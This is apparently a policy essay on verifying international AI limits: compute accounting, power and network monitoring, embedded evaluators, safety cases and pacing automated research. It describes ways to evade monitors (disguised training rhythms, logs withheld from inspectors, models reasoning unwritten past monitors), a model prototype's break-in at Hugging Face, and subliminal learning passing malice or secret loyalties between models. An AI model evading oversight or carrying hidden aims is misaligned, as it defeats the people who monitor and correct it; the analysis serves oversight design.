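PB is the amount of material at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". For computing, the equation becomes:

Unexplained work = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) − declared work

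Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice.

The nuclear remainder is rarely zero, even when nobody has stolen anything. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as residue inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent checks.

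Computing is harder to audit than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors cannot measure chip time afterward if no instrument recorded it. The plutonium at Tokai was still there, so the operator could clean out the equipment and measure it.

### How small the error has to be

Take a state with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips can do:

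10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

If inspectors cannot account for 1% of this computation, the gap is 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs larger than that. The table shows how accurate the accounting would have to be to detect a gap that large.

| Time between accounts | Work 100,000 chips could do (FLOP) | Largest tolerable error, 100,000 chips | Largest tolerable error, 1 million chips |
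|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29% | 2.9% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.1% | 0.41% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| 365 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.08% | 0.008% |

The last column matters because, according to Baker and colleagues, frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

Weekly accounts can tolerate an error of 4%, which is much more achievable than 0.08%. But they can miss a training run spread over many weeks, because a developer can pause the run, save the weights and continue the following week. If inspectors ignored every weekly gap below 4%, a developer could take about 10²⁴ FLOP each week and have more than 5 × 10²⁵ by the end of the year. Nuclear inspectors call this protracted diversion.

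Inspectors therefore also have to add up the gaps over time. Random errors would partly cancel out, so 52 independent weekly errors of 4% would come to only about 0.6% of the year's work. A constant error, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about utilisation, would not cancel out.

Utilisation is the hardest number to get right. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the code. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the developer declares 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work and inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 62.5 million chip-hours. The remaining 9.5 million would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fourteen times MIRI's line. If utilisation was actually 35%, the declared work accounts for 71.4 million chip-hours, and the rest would be enough for only about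 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the line.

Inspectors could assume that all code is highly efficient, so that a state could not gain hidden chip time by writing faster code than they expected. But an honest developer with slower code would then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a developer reach the assumed efficiency. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival, but expect the gains to be limited because good training runs already reach about 50% efficiency.

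### Finding the chips

The calculation can be no more accurate than the count of chips it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways for a government to check this count without the other state's permission. Customs records can show that a country is importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, banks can flag large purchases, and infrared satellites can detect the heat from a large site. Each method has gaps. Customs records, for instance, don't cover chips made domestically.

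Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while developers can increasingly spread a training run over many small sites that would each be hard to spot. Inspectors would record chips as they left the factory and check random samples for as long as the chips last. They would need other ways to find chips already in use, starting with reports from the owners.

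Site visits can then confirm that the declared chips are where the state says they are. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say states could begin such visits immediately, which makes this the method most ready for use. But a visit doesn't show what the chips have been computing.

Even a very good count could miss enough chips to matter. About 1,000 hidden chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and about 80 could do it in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone, so 80 would be about one in 20,000 of them. Customs officers and satellites have little chance of finding so few, but a much better chance of finding the 8,000 chips needed to do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days.

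IFP wants American intelligence agencies to search for unreported data centres, much as they track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency. Informers would also help, since many people work on a large model and any of them might expose a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers. A secret project run mostly by AI systems would still need people to build and maintain its data centre, but it would need far fewer people who understood what it was training.

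### Metering power

Inspectors also need to know how hard the known chips have worked. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating this from a site's electricity use, but expect this rough measure to catch only large violations. Energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because of temperature. That variation is as large as the entire error allowed in the 30-day example.

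*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden within a given record of power use. It says it is an open question how tight such a limit can be in practice.

Power use can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' questions don't share this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. It needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes two readings a second.

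In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, but it also raised a false alarm in 1% of the periods without a large training run. With 288 such periods in a day, a site with no large run would produce about three false alarms daily. Inspectors would do better to combine the readings from a full day. With that much data, the program caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues could find, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

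In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. A secret run that would otherwise take 10²⁴ FLOP would then need roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁴, which would leave a larger gap in the account.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues tested the program only on simulated power data, in which the training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak computing power. A developer that diverted 1% of its chips would produce a much fainter rhythm, which could go unnoticed among the small training jobs that a data centre normally runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

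Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable, sampling ten million times a second, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Measuring every chip this way would require millions of sensors, and the inspected state would worry about what else they recorded.

### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without exposing secrets. Inspectors' equipment would store a timestamped hash of all the traffic, but not the traffic itself. If inspectors later asked about a certain hour, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes, which would be hard to do with an explanation invented afterwards.

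This would be good evidence about a known data centre. It would reveal nothing about a hidden one, which the proposal explicitly leaves out.

Baker and colleagues also consider recording the traffic between individual chips. Inspectors would learn much more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips. The operator would also have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

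### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A state could hide a gap in its account of computing power by declaring work it never did. Inspectors can guard against this by repeating some of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the declared training steps from the first, and check that the result is very close to the second. To check ordinary use of a model, they would run the same inputs again and compare the answers.

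A state hiding a 10²⁴ FLOP run among 10²⁶ FLOP of work would have to invent about 1% of the work it declared. If inspectors repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces of the declared work, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false piece. If each piece were a ten-thousandth of the total, repeating them would take 3% of the original computing, or about 3,000 chips for a month, in a facility that both states trusted. Smaller pieces would take less computing to repeat.

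The two results may differ slightly even if the state is honest, because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove this variation with little overhead when they run a finished model, but removing it from training is harder. A state might also construct false records that pass the comparison. Researchers have proposed further checks to catch such records, but have tested them only in a few experiments.

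Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a trial version that combines re-running with network recording on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Trying to defeat the methods is the right kind of test, but Amodo reports no results from either project and has an interest in promoting the technology.

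### Reports from the chips themselves

The chips themselves would provide the most precise account. A chip could keep a signed record of every program it ran, so inspectors wouldn't have to infer the work from the chip's power use. It could also help prove its location by replying to servers in several known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

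Both methods depend on a secret key inside the chip, and a state that extracted the key could forge the records or the location. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about current chips. They describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Manufacturers could instead attach a secure processor to existing chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In August 2026, IFP still described chip mechanisms, data-centre metering and re-running as immature. It said that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people were working on technical AI verification.

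Harack and colleagues' estimate of about five years of serious effort therefore seems more realistic than a much shorter one. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. They could count chips soon, but they could not yet prove to within 1% what the chips had done.

### When the account doesn't balance

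Inspectors would regularly find unexplained gaps, and most would probably have innocent causes such as idle machines, failed runs or slow code. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the site or team more closely, and finally ask for access that the agreement doesn't normally allow. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a state could not combine several doubtful gaps into one large violation.

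Each stage takes time, so if automated research makes models improve quickly, a state might finish its secret model and use it to build another before inspectors reach the third stage.

### Reinforcement learning and research agents

Compute accounting works best when training looks different from ordinary use, but automated research makes the two look more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses chips in the same way as answering customers does. Only the updates to the weights look like conventional training, so inspectors watching for the pattern of a large training run could miss much of the training.

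Even a small share of the computing that a large developer uses to run its models is significant. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day to generate the 10¹³ tokens that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. If a developer diverted 1% of this computing to generating attempts for a secret model, the diverted computing would total 10²⁴ FLOP in 50 days.

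Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users but not the large updates needed for training across many groups. This would obstruct a conventional training run but would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of the chips could generate attempts and send only text to a smaller group that updated the weights.

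Re-running training is also harder. One defence against false training records is to have the developer use its data in a random order it can't choose. Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

Research agents create a similar problem. A developer may truthfully declare that a million copies of a model spent the month writing and testing code. Inspectors could confirm how much computing power this used without learning whether the agents were fixing a website or designing a forbidden model. The agents may also run thousands of small experiments, each far below any threshold for training.

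The parties could reduce these problems by counting the computing power used to generate training data as part of training, and by keeping the chips that serve customers separate from those used for research. Inspectors could then concentrate on the research chips. They would have to read samples of the agents' work to find out what it was for, which is a task for AI inspectors.

### Thresholds that go out of date

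As algorithms improve, a fixed computing threshold permits more capable models each year, but researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which implies about a sixfold gain each year. Estimates that give more weight to better data and post-training can reach tenfold or more.

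The table shows what each rate would do to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would have needed at signing | Limit needed to keep the original strictness | Tolerable error in 30 days, 100,000 chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.11% |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.03% |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 0.01% |

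If the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold each year, the parties could lower the limit annually and hope that their instruments improved as quickly. If it fell tenfold each year, then within two years 40 of the chips in the example could achieve in about a week what had taken a run just large enough to be prohibited at signing. No method of tracking chips could find a cluster that small.

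These rates may overstate what a secret project could do. Some new methods work well only at large scale, and a hidden team might not have its country's best algorithms. But automated research could make the problem much worse. If software improved ten times faster than the middle estimate, the limit would weaken as much in 73 days as the table shows for two years.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely with a fixed amount of computing. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap. Governments that need more time could limit chip manufacturing and perhaps the largest experiments on new algorithms. Both limits would be costly, and the second would require inspectors to tell one experiment from another.

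### The smallest model inspectors could rule out

The amount of computing a state could hide depends on the size of the measurement error and the number of declared chips. With 100,000 chips and a constant error of 1%, a state could hide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret base model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁴. With a million chips, the hidden amount could reach 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10% error would make both amounts ten times larger. Nobody has yet shown that the error can be kept even to 1% in a working data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

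Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity that uses thousands of chips over several months. Four thousand chips running for three months at 40% utilisation do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so detecting undeclared use of around 10²⁵ FLOP seems a reasonable target for a mature system. That would expose most secret attempts to train a competitive new base model, provided the chip count was nearly complete.

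It would not be enough for post-training. MIRI's limit for such runs is 10²³ FLOP, which 100,000 chips can do in about 40 minutes. A state with a large, legally trained base model could make a much more dangerous version of it without leaving a gap that inspectors could distinguish from ordinary error.

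## Certifying the research process instead of each model

A developer can repeat post-training faster than inspectors can test the resulting models, and most post-training uses too little computing power to stand out in records of chip use. Process certification is meant to get around both problems. Inspectors approve a developer's process for making models, then monitor whether the developer follows it. A model made by the approved process needs only a short check.

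Suppose a new model appears every 10 days, far too often for two inspection teams to examine each one. If the teams spent the first 60 days examining the research process and the rest of the year monitoring it, every later model would come from a process they knew. As long as that process stayed the same, the number of models would hardly affect their workload.

Inspecting the development process can also reveal things that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Apollo sells evaluations of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in this argument,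 but the break-in supports it because the model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What a certificate would have to cover

| Part of the process | What inspectors would approve | What they could check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and objectives | Sources of data, models that write any of it, behaviour that earns a reward | Random samples of data and the programs that grade answers |
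| Permissions of research agents | Actions an agent may take without a person's approval | Access settings and logs of agents' actions |
| Tests for each model | Tests, pass marks and what happens after a failure | Repeat tests on a sample of models |
| Records | What the developer logs and who can delete it | Comparison with chip and network records |
| Changes to the process | Who may change each part, and which changes need inspectors' approval | Version history of the training code |

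The last row matters most, because without it a developer could obtain a certificate and rewrite the process the next day. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the models in use came from the certified process. A certificate wouldn't cover a laboratory the state hasn't declared, so the parties would still have to count chips.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) sets out Whole-Lab Inspection, the one detailed proposal designed for rival states. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read logs, code, internal messages and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything.

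Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they were research into more capable models. They could check the limits on how long AI agents work unattended and whether agents may start training runs. They could also read post-training data to see which skills it develops. For post-training, the proposal has a clear advantage over compute accounting, because even a small run would normally leave code, job records and messages between colleagues.

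The main advantage the commentary claims for this approach is that it needs no new technology, since AI companies already keep extensive logs and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. It compares hiding an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This seems too optimistic, because a controller has his own radar, while these inspectors would depend on monitoring systems that the inspected company runs. Its government could order the company to keep certain jobs out of the logs. The commentary also suggests using the company's own AI agents to search its records, but a rival would be unwise to trust them. Inspectors would need an independent record to compare with the logs, such as network traffic, and the equipment for that is still at the trial stage.

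### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

No rival states have tried anything like this, but American companies have begun letting outsiders work inside them. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

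Amodei proposes these embedded evaluators for domestic oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes them among his principles for American legislation, and his plan deals with China in a separate step.

Anthropic started embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

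CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the wider access that Anthropic gave METR in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

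OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. If models appeared as often as Anthropic's did this year, about three would be developed during such a team's stay.

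OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Assessors need prior approval for substantive conversations with most employees and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

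These are guests from organisations the companies chose, and each company still kept something back. Whole-Lab Inspection would give a rival government's inspectors the internal messages that OpenAI withholds from American non-profits. A state would accept this only if it feared an uninspected opponent much more than it feared losing its secrets.

China would also have to create a new role for independent evaluators. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese rules don't provide for an independent evaluator to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

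### Safety cases before training continues

Inspectors need a written account of the process to compare with what they see, and a safety case could provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power already use them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or reactors.

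The proposed guidelines would fill in several rows of the certificate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that people and AI agents would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers would set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and would stop training if the model exceeded it. They would store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody could alter, and a monitoring system could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a treaty would need further rules for internal use.

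By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company reviews its own arguments, through an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. In September it had asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, as Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A later proposal would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, but it does not specify who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

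A company can also write a good document and not follow it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a safety case as a list of claims to check on site.

### Approved changes to medical devices

The closest legal precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before it significantly changes a medical device, a rule that does not suit AI software that improves with more data. A December 2022 law allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

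The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, and promise to release the new version only if its accuracy on a fixed set of cases doesn't fall. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release these updates without asking again, but it would need a new submission to make the program look for tumours.

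This is almost exactly what process certification needs, because a regulator approves a method once and many versions may follow. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and developers automate research partly to find changes nobody has thought of. A stroke detector also has one purpose, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. Inspectors have no comparable way to establish a general model's hidden aims. The FDA can also take a dishonest manufacturer's product off the American market, whereas a treaty inspector has no such power over a rival state.

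### Rules for making medicines

Drug regulators have relied on process control for much longer, because testing a tablet destroys it. A factory may test only 100 tablets from a batch of two million, so regulators also require it to show that its equipment and methods reliably produce the same medicine, to keep records of every batch, and to let inspectors in.

American drug rules also sort changes by risk. A manufacturer must wait for the FDA's approval before making a major change to an approved process. For most moderate changes it gives notice, often 30 days ahead, and it reports minor ones once a year.

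The comparison with drug manufacturing fails mainly because a drug company wants every tablet to be identical, while an AI developer wants each model to be better than the last. An AI research process that works as intended therefore produces something inspectors haven't seen before. A chemist can also confirm what a tablet contains, but researchers can't list what a model has learned.

A drug maker can fool inspectors even when its tablets are identical. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, had reported the fraud. That is a good reason to let AI inspectors talk to staff without the company's permission, which OpenAI's current assessors mostly can't do.

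### How many research steps to check

Thousands of research agents can do far more in a day than inspectors can read, so inspectors would have to check a sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) works out the numbers for a related scheme that tests whether staff understand their own research. It counts a completed experiment or a change to the training method as one contribution, even if it took hundreds of agent runs. A treaty could sensibly define a research step the same way.

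If a share p of the steps break the rules and inspectors check n steps at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and n at 45, this is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

| Share of steps that break the rules | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 45 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 45 | 90% |
| 1% | 230 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4.4% |

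The best argument for process certification is that inspectors wouldn't need more staff just because research became faster. The total number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so as long as that number is large, 45 checks work as well for ten million steps as for ten thousand.

Checking a random sample of research steps is effective against a careless developer, because carelessness produces many breaches. A state that wants to cheat may need only one. If a single step out of 10,000 is a forbidden training run, inspectors would have to check 9,000 steps for a 90% chance of including it in their sample. With 45 checks, their chance is less than half a percent.

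If breaches are hidden so well that inspectors recognise only one in five of those they examine, a 5% breach rate is as hard to detect as a 1% rate, and inspectors need 230 checks instead of 45. If the developer leaves the forbidden work out of its records, no number of checks on those records will find it.

Inspectors also have to choose the steps they check at random from across all the projects. Suppose a developer has 20 research projects of equal size and breaks the rules in every step of one, which is again 5% of the total. Inspectors might save time by choosing three projects at random and checking 15 steps in each, but those 45 checks would have only a 15% chance of including the project that breaks the rules.

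Bodkin and colleagues recommend looking for signs of risk when breaches are rare. Inspectors could always examine the largest training jobs and any edit to the monitoring software. They should keep some checks random, since a developer that learned the warning signs would avoid them. Repeated checks also help. At a breach rate of 1%, inspectors making 45 checks a month would probably find a breach within a year, and would take nearly three months on average. A developer producing a new model every 10 days would have made about eight by then.

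### A process that keeps changing

Automated research is meant to find better ways of making models, so when it succeeds, the process that inspectors approved changes. The certificate can then go out of date as quickly as a finding about a single model. If a developer makes an important change to its process every 10 days and each change takes inspectors 60 days to approve, they need six teams, as many as they would need to inspect every model.

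Research processes can change quickly even when people run them. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI restructured its research systems, cut off frontier training from the live internet, extended its monitoring and introduced safety cases by mid-November. Inspectors who had certified its process in June would then have been checking compliance with rules the company had largely replaced. These changes probably made OpenAI's research safer, and a treaty should not delay such improvements by two months.

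The parties could reduce the problem by certifying only the parts that ought to stay fixed, such as agents' permissions, the records and the tests, and leaving developers free to change their training methods. But a new training method can weaken a safeguard even if nobody changes the safeguard itself. For example, if agents find a more efficient method that produces models that reason without writing their reasoning down, a system that monitors written reasoning would keep running but catch much less.

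### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A developer can also follow an approved process exactly and still produce a faulty model, if an earlier model with the same fault helped to make it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in the required format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of animals.

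The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers took a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, had it write numbers too, and filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved mathematically that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. This is a problem for inspectors because in repeated post-training a model learns from tasks that earlier versions of itself wrote.

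Later studies differ on how easy the transfer is to stop. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of tokens on which teachers with different traits would have made different choices, and found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. But Andrew Draganov and colleagues designed a deliberate version for *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that survived even when another model paraphrased every training example. An accidental fault may therefore be fairly easy to remove, but a government that wanted to pass a secret loyalty from model to model could probably get it past inspectors who read the data.

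Inherited faults also undermine the sampling calculation. If the first model in a series has a hidden aim, every model descended from it may carry that aim, even if each later research step looks clean. Inspectors would have to record which models wrote training data for which others, and examine the earliest models especially carefully.

### Letting changes trigger inspections

Defenders of process certification can reply that changes to the process should trigger an inspection, as they do for medicines. The developer could make changes within agreed limits immediately, report moderate ones, and wait for approval of the few that affect permissions, records, tests or training objectives. If each approval took one team 60 days, two teams could keep up with one such change a month, but inspectors would need 20 teams if research went ten times faster and produced ten a month.

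Inspectors could sign a hash of the approved training code, and the data centre's software could block any large job whose code didn't match. Inspectors would then learn of every change to the code, without relying on the developer to say which changes are minor. This would work well against secret changes to the process, provided the state can't run jobs on other chips or tamper with the software.

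Certifying the research process doesn't deal with traits that one model passes on to the next. The training code can stay the same while a newer model takes over writing the practice tasks and grading the answers, and the subliminal learning experiments suggest that this can matter as much as a change in the code. The parties would have to count replacing any such model as a change to the process. But under fully automated research, almost every new model would help to make the next one, so inspectors would again have to examine each model before its developer could use it.

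Process certification saves the most work when research is done by people or by a model that inspectors have already cleared. The parties could preserve this saving by requiring developers to use only cleared models to write training data and run experiments. A developer could still produce any number of other models, but if each inspection took 60 days, it could start using a better model for research at most six times a year.

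## Limiting the pace of automated AI research

A rule that let developers use only cleared models for research would limit the pace of research indirectly, because developers would have to wait for inspectors to clear new models. States could also limit the pace directly, so that new models arrive no faster than inspectors can examine them.

Much of the detailed thinking on how to limit the pace comes from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it proposed slowing research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. After the employees' open letter later that month, the project's staff spent about a week drafting rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls these rules tentative but promising for an international agreement.

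### What a limit could apply to

| Limit on | How it lengthens the turnover interval | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Training runs and experiments take longer | Chip counts, power use, network records |
| Hours agents work unsupervised | Agents wait for people to review their work | Logs that the developer keeps |
| Capability gain per period | A developer that has used up its allowance has to wait | Test scores of the models it hands over |
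| Number of new models per year | The developer combines or drops updates | Hashes of the models in use |
| Age of models used in research | Each improvement takes longer to help the next | Hashes of the models on research chips |

### Capping research computing

The AI Futures Project would make each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable. A developer with 100,000 chips could use all of them to train a base model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. With only 5% of the chips, or 5,000, the same run would take nine and a half months, and an update of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 29 days instead of a day and a half.

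Companies would have to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it from capabilities research. A company that used the 25% to build better models would pay for all the computing but would have to share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start this share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. It assumes that, even with publication, the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing would.

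A company could also disguise research as customer service, for example by having another firm generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors with employee-level access might enforce that ban inside the United States. A rival state's inspectors would find it much harder, because reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does.

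A percentage limit also becomes less strict as the company adds chips and trains more efficiently. If a company doubled its chips in a year and made training six times more efficient, its 5% would achieve twelve times as much. The parties would have to keep lowering the percentage, or set the limit in chip-hours and lower it as algorithms improved.

### Limiting unsupervised work

A limit on how long agents can work unsupervised ties the pace of research to the number of people available to check it. Suppose agents have to stop after eight hours and wait for a researcher to review their work. A company with 2,000 researchers, each reviewing ten sessions a day, could run 20,000 sessions a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for about 20 million.

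This would be a drastic limit if the company obeyed it, but a rival could check little except the company's own logs. It would work better as one condition of a process certificate than as the main limit on pace.

### Capping capability gains

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. They leave open how to measure the increase and where to set the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring it with something like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, perhaps with some private tests added and more weight on risky skills. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a cap of seven points every six months would hold developers to roughly today's pace, however many AI systems did the research.

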